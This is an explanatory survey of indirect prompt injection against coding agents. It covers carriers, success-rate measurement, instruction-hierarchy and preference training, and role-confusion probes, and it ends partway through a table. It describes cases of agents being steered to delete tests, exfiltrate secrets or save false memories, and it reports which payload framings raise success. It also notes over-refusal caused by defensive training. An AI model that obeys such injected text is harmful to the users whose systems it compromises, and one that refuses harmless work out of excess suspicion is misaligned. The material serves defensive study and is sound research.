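# Why hidden-instruction attacks on coding models vary in reliability across models and safeguards

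## How an instruction hidden in code reaches a model, and what must happen for it to work

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user, such as library developers or strangers who file bug reports, and any of them can try to steer the agent by including text worded so that the model takes it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a file, a web page or a tool rather than from the user, as it usually does in software work. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) recounts how, in May 2026, version 1.10.0 of the Java testing library jqwik began printing a line that told coding agents to delete jqwik tests and code, followed by control characters that erased the line from a human's terminal.

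The same injected text may work on one model and fail on another, or work on a model in one product and fail on the same model in a different product. Much of this variation arises because an injection needs several separate things to go right, and models and products differ in each of them.

### One session, one stream of text

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, gives it tools and controls which actions need approval. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The harness sends the model a set of standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools and the developer's request. The model responds with a tool call, such as a command that runs the test suite. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model may then call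 a tool to open a source file, and the harness adds the file's contents to the conversation too. The cycle repeats until the model responds without calling a tool.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems and finds this cycle in nine. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, implements it in roughly 100 lines. It keeps a single list of messages, starting with the system prompt and the task, and adds every model reply and every command's output. The larger systems do far more, such as summarising old history when the conversation gets long, but their models also work from text the harness has put together.

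The developer's request, a comment in a source file and the output of a test all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the model has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data. Harnesses label the parts of a conversation, but these labels help only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction outside the user's messages, because developers deliberately write instructions into rules files, which set out a project's conventions. In Hermes, one of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, the harness inserts messages that the user types mid-task into the latest tool result, behind a marker meant to distinguish them from injected text. The position of text in the sequence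 therefore does not reliably show who wrote it.

Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who never talks to the model, and the user is usually the victim. The injected instruction may look harmless in itself. For example, listing a machine's environment variables is routine debugging when the developer wants it, but a step towards stealing passwords when a stranger does. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little against an instruction that is dangerous because of who gave it.

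Nobody can define an attack by its wording alone. Nakibly and Babo count a text as an attack if it tries to turn an agent against the people the agent works for, and those people did not write the text. By this definition, a project can tell its own agent to skip an issue without it being an attack, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. When they searched a month of GitHub posts for typical injection phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, many of them posts by people discussing prompt injection.

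### Carriers, and what "hidden" means

The injected text is the payload, and the place where it sits is the carrier. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats payload, carrier, concealment and delivery as separate components that an attacker can change independently. Two attacks with the same payload can therefore have different results if the agent opens the file containing one but not the file containing the other.

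The carriers below combine the taxonomy in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) with the kinds of dependency output that *protestware for coding agents* describes.

| Carrier | Who can usually write it | How it enters the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| Rules files and other instruction files for agents | The project's maintainers, or whoever published a file that the developer copied | The harness loads it, or the agent looks for it |
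| Code comments | Contributors and the authors of copied-in libraries | The agent opens the source file |
| READMEs and other documentation | The project's maintainers | The agent opens the file to learn about the project |
| Issues, pull requests and their comments | On a public project, almost anyone with an account | The agent reads them to sort, review or fix something |
| Package manifests and metadata | The package's author | The agent inspects or installs the package |
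| Program output: test results, error messages, deprecation warnings | The author of any code that runs | The harness adds the output to the conversation |
| Web pages | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there | The agent searches the web or fetches the page |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | The harness tells the model which tools it has |

Users also unknowingly pass payloads to the model. *The Summer of Johann*, a round-up of published attacks on AI products, lists pasted bug reports and automated messages among the possible routes, and notes that every attack it covers began by exposing a model to untrusted content.

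Hidden text is text that a model can read but a person does not see, often because of how a website displays a file. GitHub, for instance, never shows HTML comments, but they remain in the raw text that most agents receive. Nakibly and Babo also looked for invisible Unicode characters, text in the same colour as the page background, and styling that makes an element disappear. GitHub removes such styling, but some package registries and editor previews apply it, so a sentence in a README may be visible on one site and invisible on another. Hidden text is common and mostly harmless. Of the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments that Nakibly and Babo scanned, 4.9 million contained some, usually notes to human editors or markers left by software. Only 2,281 contained hidden text that the researchers could confirm was directed at AI, and 43 of those were attacks.

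Many experiments use "hidden" more loosely. Anyone who opens a source file or a copied rules file can read the instruction in it, but few developers check long files line by line. In the jqwik case, the source code and release notes were public, and only the printed output vanished. These differences have little effect on the model, provided the harness passes on the raw text.

### What must happen, in order

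The model first has to read the payload, and some carriers make that nearly certain. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared a set-up that put a project's instruction file into the prompt on every turn with one in which the agent chose when to open reference files. A payload would be more likely to be read in the first set-up. Agents also read files that the user hasn't mentioned. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted payloads in rules files for the coding editor Cursor, and 18 of 20 attacks still worked when the user's request did not mention the rules file. Harnesses can also change or remove a payload before the model reads it. For most web pages, Claude Code gives its model an answer that a separate model call has drawn from the page, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so a payload on the page may never arrive in its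 original words. Nakibly and Babo tested the effect of removing the text altogether when they replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, but no model carried out any once the researchers stripped the HTML comments.

After reading the text, the model has to treat it as an instruction addressed to it, not as something to summarise or skip. Timing seems to matter. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that, in 20 scenarios involving tasks such as calendars and email, the odds of success fell roughly threefold for each turn the payload was delayed, over the first three turns. These scenarios cannot show whether coding agents behave the same way in much longer sessions.

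The model must then follow the instruction rather than refuse it. A model can recognise an attack without declining to help with it. In the small model Qwen3-4B, *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) locates recognition and refusal at different depths of the network. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running inside Cursor, showed a similar gap in one test by Liu and colleagues. It called an injected change to a login setting a sensitive operation and asked the user to review it, but proposed the command anyway.

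The model must then be able to carry out the instruction, which means finding the right file or writing a command that works, sometimes over several steps. In one scenario that Liu and colleagues ran on five combinations of editor and model, attacks that began but failed partway made up less than 3% of tests, presumably because most of the payloads needed only a short command. More demanding payloads leave more room for error. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed about 460,000 submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which participants attacked an email assistant. In 0.72% of submissions, the attack fully succeeded, meaning that the assistant sent an email with the right content to the right address. In another 0.98%, the assistant made a tool call but got the content or the address wrong.

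Last, the harness has to allow the action, and harness designs differ greatly. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that limits what a command can access on the machine. Mini-SWE-Agent has little more than limits on cost and number of steps. The user's settings matter as much as the vendor's design. According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), Claude Code shows each command to the user for approval, whereas the command-line versions of Copilot, Codex and Cursor run commands without asking if the user starts them with confirmation turned off.

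### The chain as a product

Since each condition presupposes the ones before it, the chance that an injection succeeds is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(read) × P(taken as an instruction, given read) × P(willing, given both) × P(able, given all three) × P(allowed, given all four)

The condition after each "given" is essential. P(able), for example, is the chance that the model completes the task given that it has read the payload, taken it as an instruction and started to follow it. The factors may well be related, because a model is more likely to attempt an action that looks ordinary, and a tired developer is more likely to approve it. The formula accounts for this if each factor is estimated only from cases that passed the earlier steps.

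The example below uses invented figures. It uses one factor, "obeys", to cover both whether the model takes the text as an instruction and whether it is willing to follow it, because an outside observer usually sees only whether the agent acted.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the payload | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Obeys it, having read it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Carries it out correctly, having obeyed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
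| Harness allows the action | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chance of success | about 8% | 24% |

The attack is about three times as likely to work on B as on A. The difference in harnesses accounts for a factor of 5 and B's more obedient model for a factor of only 1.6, while A's wider reading and greater skill partly offset both. If A's user switches off approvals, so that its harness allows everything, the attack's chance of success on A rises from 8% to about 41%. A is then more vulnerable than B, even though its model hasn't changed. This reversal happens once A's harness lets through more than about 59% of the injected actions.

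A model that programs better is also better at carrying out an attacker's instructions, so upgrading to one makes attacks more likely to succeed unless it also obeys injected text less often. If B's vendor installs a model that is as competent as A's but obeys injected text as often as B's current one, the chance of success on B rises from 24% to 43%.

Real data seldom come in the form the formula needs. Hashmi and colleagues report that in the first phase of LLMail-Inject, 97.7% of submissions reached the assistant's context, 50.6% got past the defences, 11.1% triggered a tool call and 0.8% succeeded in full. These are shares of all submissions, and the categories overlap, so multiplying them would give a meaningless number. They do show that a payload can pass several stages and still fail.

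### Attack success rate

Most experiments report only the final result, as an attack success rate. This is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the hidden instruction, under the test's own definition of success. It estimates the product of the probabilities of each step for one set of attacks and one configuration, so very different step probabilities can produce the same rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of such rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. Their running example is jailbreaking, but the argument also applies to injection.

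Liu and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 84% for coding editors, while the email challenge produced a rate of 0.8% in its first phase. These figures don't show that coding editors are a hundred times as easy to attack.

The studies count different events as successful attacks. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command matching the payload's intent, even if the command did not achieve its purpose. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes had run to completion. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a test set of 45 bug-fixing tasks of which 35 contain payloads, blocks network access but still counts an attempt to send secrets out as a success for the attacker. *Divide and Inject* (2026) applies a stricter rule, under which the agent must perform the right action on relevant content and direct it at the correct target. If an agent tries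 to send out a password file but gets the address wrong, the attack could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in another. CodeIPI's headline "accuracy" figure requires the agent both to resist the payload and to fix the bug, so GPT-4o-mini scored 40.0% despite resisting 85.7% of injections.

The testers may also have fixed some of the factors in advance. Liu and colleagues turned on automatic approval in both editors they tested, which sets the harness's factor at or near 1, so their rates do not measure how often a developer would have stopped the command. CodeIPI by default gives the agent a prompt that warns against injection. Both choices are reasonable, but each changes what the test measures.

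Attackers differ in what they know and whether they can learn from failure. The payloads that Liu and colleagues used followed a fixed template. LLMail-Inject collected adaptive attacks, which attackers revise in response to the defence they face. Some real attackers also research their targets. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, 9 named the target agent's actual tools or output fields. Other tests measure transfer, which is how often an attack found to work on one model also works on another. A low transfer rate is little evidence of how often an attacker who can practise on the target itself would succeed.

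The number of attempts matters just as much, since a payload with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison had judged a jailbreaking method by its best result out of 392 responses, for a success rate of 89%, and a rival method by a single response, for a rate of 31%.

Measured success rates also depend on which attacks are included in the test. Liu and colleagues rewrote payload descriptions that contained openly malicious language, partly because such language would have triggered the models' safety mechanisms. The email challenge's data include failed submissions as well as successful ones, which lowers the average success rate. Selection can also bias comparisons between models. If researchers keep only the payloads that worked on one model and then try them on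 another, the first will tend to look more vulnerable whether or not it is.

Scoring errors can distort the result after all this. Researchers often leave the verdict to an automatic judge, and Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate one should expect it to report is

expected rate = (share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it miscounts as successes) × (1 − α)

where α is the true chance of success. Suppose that α is 0.5 for two models. A judge that catches 90% of the first model's real successes and miscounts 30% of its failures will report 60% on average. If it catches 76% and miscounts 16% for the second model, it will report 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and the whole gap of 14 points comes from its mistakes.

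## Theory and laboratory probes: why models treat outside text as a command

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a form, and a badly written program pastes it into its own command and runs the result. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the input can't change what the command does. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare this with language models, which have no such separation. In their analogy, a model runs every instruction with the full privileges of an operating system's core, whoever wrote it.

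### One channel for commands and data

A standard language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes all the vectors through the same layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. Role markers, the special tokens that show where a system prompt, user message or tool output begins and ends, go through the same layers. No step in the calculation checks whether an instruction came from someone with the right to give it.

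*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a well-written software library stops text inside a tool's output from producing a genuine marker, so an attacker cannot actually end the tool's message and begin a user's. But the library only guarantees that the labels are correct. Whether the model gives less authority to text with a low-ranking label depends on what it has learned.

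*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training data now consist largely of conversations divided into roles, in which the assistant almost always does what the system prompt asks. Models trained on these conversations learn to follow some roles more readily than others, without anyone planning it. Developers then add training on which roles should take priority. Both kinds of training vary by developer, so models differ in where they draw the line between data and instruction.

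### Training a model to rank its sources

A 2024 OpenAI method by Wallace and colleagues ranks system messages above user messages, and both above tool output. To teach a model to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit with higher ones, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across ranks and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top. When instructions conflicted with higher-ranking ones, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranking ones. For web browsing, they rewarded a second model for planting instructions in search results that misled the first, then trained the first to give the same answer it gave without those instructions.

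This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved robustness by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. But the trained model refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Only describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well than the training.

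The method treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore. This suits an assistant that summarises web pages, but not a coding agent that has to follow a project's rules files.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, present OpenAI's later version. It has four ranks, with the application's developer between the system and the user, and it states the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the role at rank i, counting down from the top. Then

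Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system prompt requires output in JSON, the user asks for the capital of Italy, and a web page contains an instruction to reply in plain prose. A JSON response containing "Rome" follows the system prompt and answers the user. No response can be both JSON and plain prose, so the model should disregard the web page's instruction.

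The rule, read literally, allows some injections. If a user asks for a bug fix and a code comment contains an instruction to make an extra network request, one response can do both, so the comment's instruction remains in force unless a higher-ranking role has forbidden it. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem by treating unrelated instructions as conflicting.

Guo and colleagues built training tasks that each contain a high-ranking instruction, a gap for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the response. An attacker model fills the gap by proposing a message, testing it on the current version of the target model, and revising it within a fixed number of tries. The target then produces several responses to the final message, the program scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. As the target improves, the attacker has to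 find stronger attacks. The tasks are easy, so a failure usually means that the target ranked the instructions wrongly, not that it was unable to do the task.

Some of the tasks only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A model can therefore score higher on an injection test just by refusing more often.

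The trained version of GPT-5-Mini resisted 100% of the attacks in OpenAI's internal set of agent injections, up from 44% before training. On the public test CyberSecEval 2, it improved only from 88% to 91%. The researchers also paid people to attack the model on the training tasks and revise their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. An attacker model that trained against the finished version also kept improving. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is thus weak evidence that a model will resist attackers who can adapt.

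OpenAI has since trained an attacker through large-scale self-play and used it to harden GPT-5.6, as described in *GPT-Red* (2026). *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) trains models to reason about which instruction should take priority. It reports gains of about 20% in tests with conflicting instructions, across several model families.

Other researchers want finer rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a numerical privilege to any stretch of text, and finds that current models respond differently when the numbers change but their order stays the same. These models have therefore not learned the ranking as a rule.

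### Training a preference against injected text

*SecAlign* (2024) treats resistance to injection as a preference a model can learn. Each training example starts with an ordinary instruction and its data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. The researchers insert an unrelated instruction into the data, then prepare one response to the real instruction and another to the injected one. The response to the real instruction is always the preferred one, so nobody has to compare the two.

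The model then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change in the probabilities counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. With β at 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the good response and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

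When Chen and colleagues applied the original recipe to the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, the share of legitimate tasks the model completed on AgentDojo, a test of agents that call tools, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The recipe had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was sometimes the user's.

Their revised recipe, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the beginning. It also takes the good and bad responses from the starting model rather than from an older dataset. Varying the position alone raised the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. Replacing the starting model's responses with ones written by GPT-5 raised the attack success rate on SEP, a test with thousands of different injected instructions, from 4.0% to 36.2%. Because of details like these, two developers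 who both train a model against injection could end up with very different levels of protection.

With the full recipe, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Attacks optimised against the model's own parameters were much harder to stop. On a simpler test, they succeeded 98.1% of the time before training and still succeeded 47.1% of the time afterwards.

### What the role probes measured

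A model may follow an injection because it mistakes a web page's text for the user's, or it may identify the source correctly and follow the injection anyway. Behaviour alone cannot show which happened. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tried to distinguish the two by looking inside models. An accompanying forum post is titled "A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection".

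The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates a property of the text from a model's internal activations (the vectors inside its layers). In ordinary conversations, text between user markers also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the markers or the style. To avoid this, the researchers wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because only the markers changed, the probe could learn only their effect. For each token, the probe gives the probability that the model represents the token as belonging to each role. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness".

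The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations. In a chat about growing tomatoes with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. In a larger test of 200 conversations, they compared how four open-weight models represented users' messages inside user markers and inside tool markers.

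| Model | Userness in user markers | Userness in tool markers | Probability of the tool role in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tool markers lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but style had a far larger effect in all four models.

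Ye and colleagues tested whether this confusion correlates with obeying hidden commands. They hid a command to send out a file of secrets in web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. They kept the command fixed and introduced it in 212 different ways, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

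A separate attack imitated a model's own reasoning to justify a harmful request. It succeeded about 61% of the time, but only 10% when another model reworded the argument in plainer language. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), reproduced the main effects on gpt-oss-20b but questioned whether role confusion causes the obedience. Style might change both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour without one causing the other. When he pushed the model's activations along the probe's reasoning direction, attack success barely changed. A direction chosen specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the test was too weak to settle the question. Replacing the activations of successful attacks with those of the plainer versions cut success from 75% to 25%, but random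 changes of the same size had the same effect. His experiments used only 16 harmful requests.

Ye replied in the comments that the web-page experiment had varied only the introduction to a fixed command. He argued that any hidden factor that tracks the real markers, responds to claims about the speaker and affects obedience would amount to role. The introduction could still affect the probe's reading and the model's obedience separately. Steering the model along a better-chosen direction gives more direct evidence. Pushing gpt-oss-20b along the difference between a command introduced as user text and the same command introduced as tool text raises attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%. This supports the causal account for commands that pose as the user's, but the question is still open for imitated reasoning.

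*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tested similar probes as injection detectors on a Qwen model and a Gemma model. They scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the signal exists in other model families, but the probes are far from reliable detectors.

### Markers, tokens and distance

Each developer chooses its own role markers, which may combine reserved tokens with role names and line breaks. Many reasoning models also nest the reasoning inside the assistant's turn. If a harness fails to neutralise text that matches a model family's markers, the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may turn that text into the actual reserved tokens. The attacker has then inserted a real role boundary into the model's input. In a model family with different markers, the same characters become ordinary word fragments.

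Text resembling role markers may have some effect even when it is split into ordinary fragments, because a model can learn from its training text what such markers usually mean. In forum tests that followed the probe study, Fisher found that such text affected some models more than others, though there were few trials per condition. Training a model to respect markers also makes a successful forgery more useful to an attacker, so *When Context Gets Root* treats correct labelling as a security requirement.

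Tokenisation also affects which concealed text a model can read. Most hidden text reaches the model as ordinary text, but invisible Unicode characters may not. A tokeniser that works on bytes can represent them, often as several rare tokens each, while one that cleans up its input first may drop them. Even if the characters reach the model, it can follow the message only if it has learned to decode those tokens. One model may therefore be able to read an instruction that another model, given the same file, cannot.

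Even a missing space can affect the probe's reasoning score. In gpt-oss-20b, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so its first word has no space before it. Tokenisers often use different tokens for a word with and without a leading space. Ye and colleagues found that one common word strongly increased the score when it had no leading space, but not when it had one.

Distance also matters because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and harnesses often shorten long histories. A payload or the user's instructions may disappear before the model acts on them. Text that stays in the context may also lose authority. In the probe study, the score for the system role fell steadily the further a token was from the start, and inserting system markers did not restore it. This could explain an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. A safety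 rule near the end of a long system prompt may therefore carry less weight than the same rule near the beginning.

Length can also help an attacker. The score for imitated reasoning started low and rose as the model read more of it. Ye and colleagues suggest this might explain why some very long attacks work, but did not test it.

### Testing the explanation against differences between models

If models infer roles from style, then models with similar styles should share weaknesses. Evidence from Ye and colleagues fits this prediction. They developed their imitated-reasoning attack on OpenAI models, and the unmodified attack also succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi K2 and 74% on MiniMax M2. They noticed that the reasoning styles of several model families had become similar.

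Role confusion explains much less well why one model resists an attack that works on another. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary commands in web pages, without imitated reasoning, gpt-oss-20b followed 26% of them and the other models at most 2%. But gpt-oss-120b represents user-style text inside tool markers as user text almost as strongly as gpt-oss-20b does, at 85% against 88%. The comparison is rough because those scores come from ordinary conversations, not the attacks, but it suggests that the larger model resists better because of what happens after it mistakes tool text for user text. Outsiders can't check this on commercial models because the probes need access to a model's activations.

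Ye and colleagues believe that today's models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* reports results consistent with this for older commercial models. GPT-5 carried out only 0.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, which try to trigger a malicious tool call, but 52.6% of those in SEP, where the injected instructions are mostly harmless. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.3% and 74.6%. A model that reliably ignored instructions from low-ranking sources would do well on both. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because SEP counts an attack as successful if any of six versions works.

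Meta-SecAlign's improvement is harder to explain as memorisation of attacks. Chen and colleagues gave models 804 sentences containing instructions and asked them to reword each one more clearly. The original Llama model did this correctly for 19.8% of the sentences, and the trained model for 78.9%. The sentences contained no attacks to recognise, so the trained model had become better at handling instructions as data. It still does not separate the two reliably, since the optimised attacks worked nearly half the time.

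Some differences between models have nothing to do with roles. Before defensive training, injections that only asked the model to print a phrase succeeded 87% to 100% of the time against four models from the Llama and Qwen families. In AgentDojo, where the injection required a tool call, the success rates ranged from 3.4% to 26.7%. The lowest rate was for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that completed only 43% of legitimate tasks, and the highest was for a 27-billion-parameter one that completed 90%. The small model's apparent resistance may largely be a lack of skill.

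### Whether another architecture could separate the channels

Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes the probe study's prediction that, without genuine role perception, defence "will remain a perpetual whack-a-mole game". A broader argument against any general solution is that a coding agent is useful because outside text changes what it does. It uses error messages to find which file to fix and a README to learn how to build the project. Blocking all such influence would make it useless, so a defence has to separate legitimate influence from illegitimate, and attackers can write text to look legitimate. They can also keep trying new wordings, and training can cover only some of them. Making a model more suspicious also has a drawback, as Ye and colleagues point out, because a model that distrusts every request to upload a file will distrust the user's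 requests too.

This is a strong argument against relying on a model's judgement of the text alone. It is not a proof that every design must fail, and some researchers have proposed carrying the source of a text separately from its wording. Wallace and colleagues suggested in 2024 that special embeddings could mark each message's rank, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists "instructional segment embeddings" among the existing methods. In its simplest form, the model's input for token i becomes

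xᵢ = E(tokenᵢ) + R(roleᵢ)

where E is the usual vector for the token and R is a vector for its role, which the harness assigns. An attacker who controls only the wording cannot change R, and unlike a marker at the start of a message, it accompanies every token. But the layers that follow still mix all the tokens together, and the model still has to learn to give R more weight than style. The design makes the source harder to forge without forcing the model to respect it. A guarantee like the one databases have would require software to keep outside text away from whatever chooses the agent's actions.

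For coding agents, either approach also depends on someone knowing which files the agent should follow. Chen and colleagues state that their defence does not protect an agent that must work out for itself which part of its input to follow. A coding agent faces this problem whenever a file in the repository might hold either the project's own rules or a stranger's additions to them.

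## Experiments on wording: subtle and overt instructions

If a model judges a text's authority partly by its style, an attacker can change the result by rewording the same request. Instructions vary separately in how forceful they sound and how obviously harmful they are, so ranking them on one scale from subtle to overt, and expecting the subtle ones to work better, can be misleading. For example, a README can politely ask an agent to upload a password file, which is obviously harmful, and a rules file can order it in capital letters to run the code formatter, which is harmless.

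The word "subtle" can refer to at least five properties of an instruction: how forceful it is, whether obeying it means dropping the user's task, whether it mentions harm or rule-breaking, how well it fits what the agent is already doing, and whether a person would notice it. An attacker can change each of these separately. Most experiments have changed two or more at once, which makes it harder to tell which one affected the results.

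### The wording test in AIShellJack

Liu and colleagues tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with their framework AIShellJack, which contains 314 payloads covering 70 attack techniques. They based the payloads on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use, and on a library of small Linux tests that gives a command for each technique and a description of what the command does. Most payloads contained only the description, such as an instruction to identify all environment variables, so the agent had to write the command itself.

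The researchers removed the hostile wording from each description, put the description into their fixed template, and inserted the result into rules files for five projects, in languages including TypeScript, Python and C++. A script opened each project in the editor and asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules file. Each case ran once, in May 2025, with automatic approval on and three minutes for the agent to respond. When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Success rates in Copilot were lower.

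Liu and colleagues tested how much the template mattered by running 20 data-collection payloads in Cursor under different framings. The default template gave the task priority over all other work and offered a technical justification for it.

| Framing of the payload | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Priority and justification (default) | 15 |
| Priority only | 17 |
| Justification only | 0 |
| Minimal context | 1 |
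| Default framing, different position in the file | 19 |

Overtly commanding text succeeded far more often here. All 15 payloads that worked under the default framing failed when only the justification remained. If the framing made no difference, each payload whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the probability of all 15 changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 1 in 16,000. The difference between 15 and 17 successes is much weaker evidence and may be chance, because successes ranged from 15 to 19 when the researchers kept the payloads fixed and reworded the user's request.

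The test leaves some doubt about why priority mattered so much. Cursor's automatic mode picks the model, so the payloads may not all have gone to the same one. The priority framing also changed two things at once, making the command stronger and telling the agent to act on it before starting the refactoring. An agent that put off a less pressing task might have run out of time. Since rules files are full of commands, a forceful order also looks more normal in one than it would in an error message.

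These payloads were also overt only in tone, since their cleaned-up wording hid their purpose. The result doesn't show how well an equally forceful payload would work if it openly described a theft.

### How forcefully the text commands

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, varied tone more systematically, though not in a coding task. Their attack hides text in a document so that an assistant with long-term memory saves a false fact about the user. They wrote the request in five ways, combined each with four ways of setting it off from the rest of the document, and tested all 20 versions on 30 examples with three models, for a total of 120 trials per wording on each model.

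| Wording | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to save the fact | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent order | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Conversational request to remember it | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Minimal note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Indirect remark | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Changing the wording could shift a model's average by more than 90 percentage points, while changing how the text was set off from the document shifted it by less than 5 for every model. Making an explicit request urgent did not make it more effective on Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the urgent version did 10 points worse than the plain one, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce with 120 trials each.

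The two softest wordings almost never worked, but they also contained barely any request. A remark that mentions a fact in passing gives the assistant no particular reason to call its memory tool, so its failure may have little to do with politeness. Success in this test seems to depend on whether the text contains an explicit request, not on how forceful it is.

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, found a similar pattern in software documentation. They edited the setup sections of 500 real READMEs to include requests to send out private files, then gave the READMEs to a computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7. An attack counted as a success only if the private data reached an outside server. Direct commands succeeded most often. Requests worded as team practice or company policy were moderately successful, and suggestions led to more refusals. In its logs, the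 agent tended to identify suggestions as optional and skip them.

In all these tests, a model might respond to the tone itself or use it to recognise an attack. An experiment with a harmless instruction removes the second possibility. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the end of a project's own instruction file: the agent had to put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. They wrote the rule in four styles and ran each version three times on 86 tasks from 10 repositories. A session counted as compliant only if every affected function had the comment.

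| Model and harness | Direct order | Order with a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
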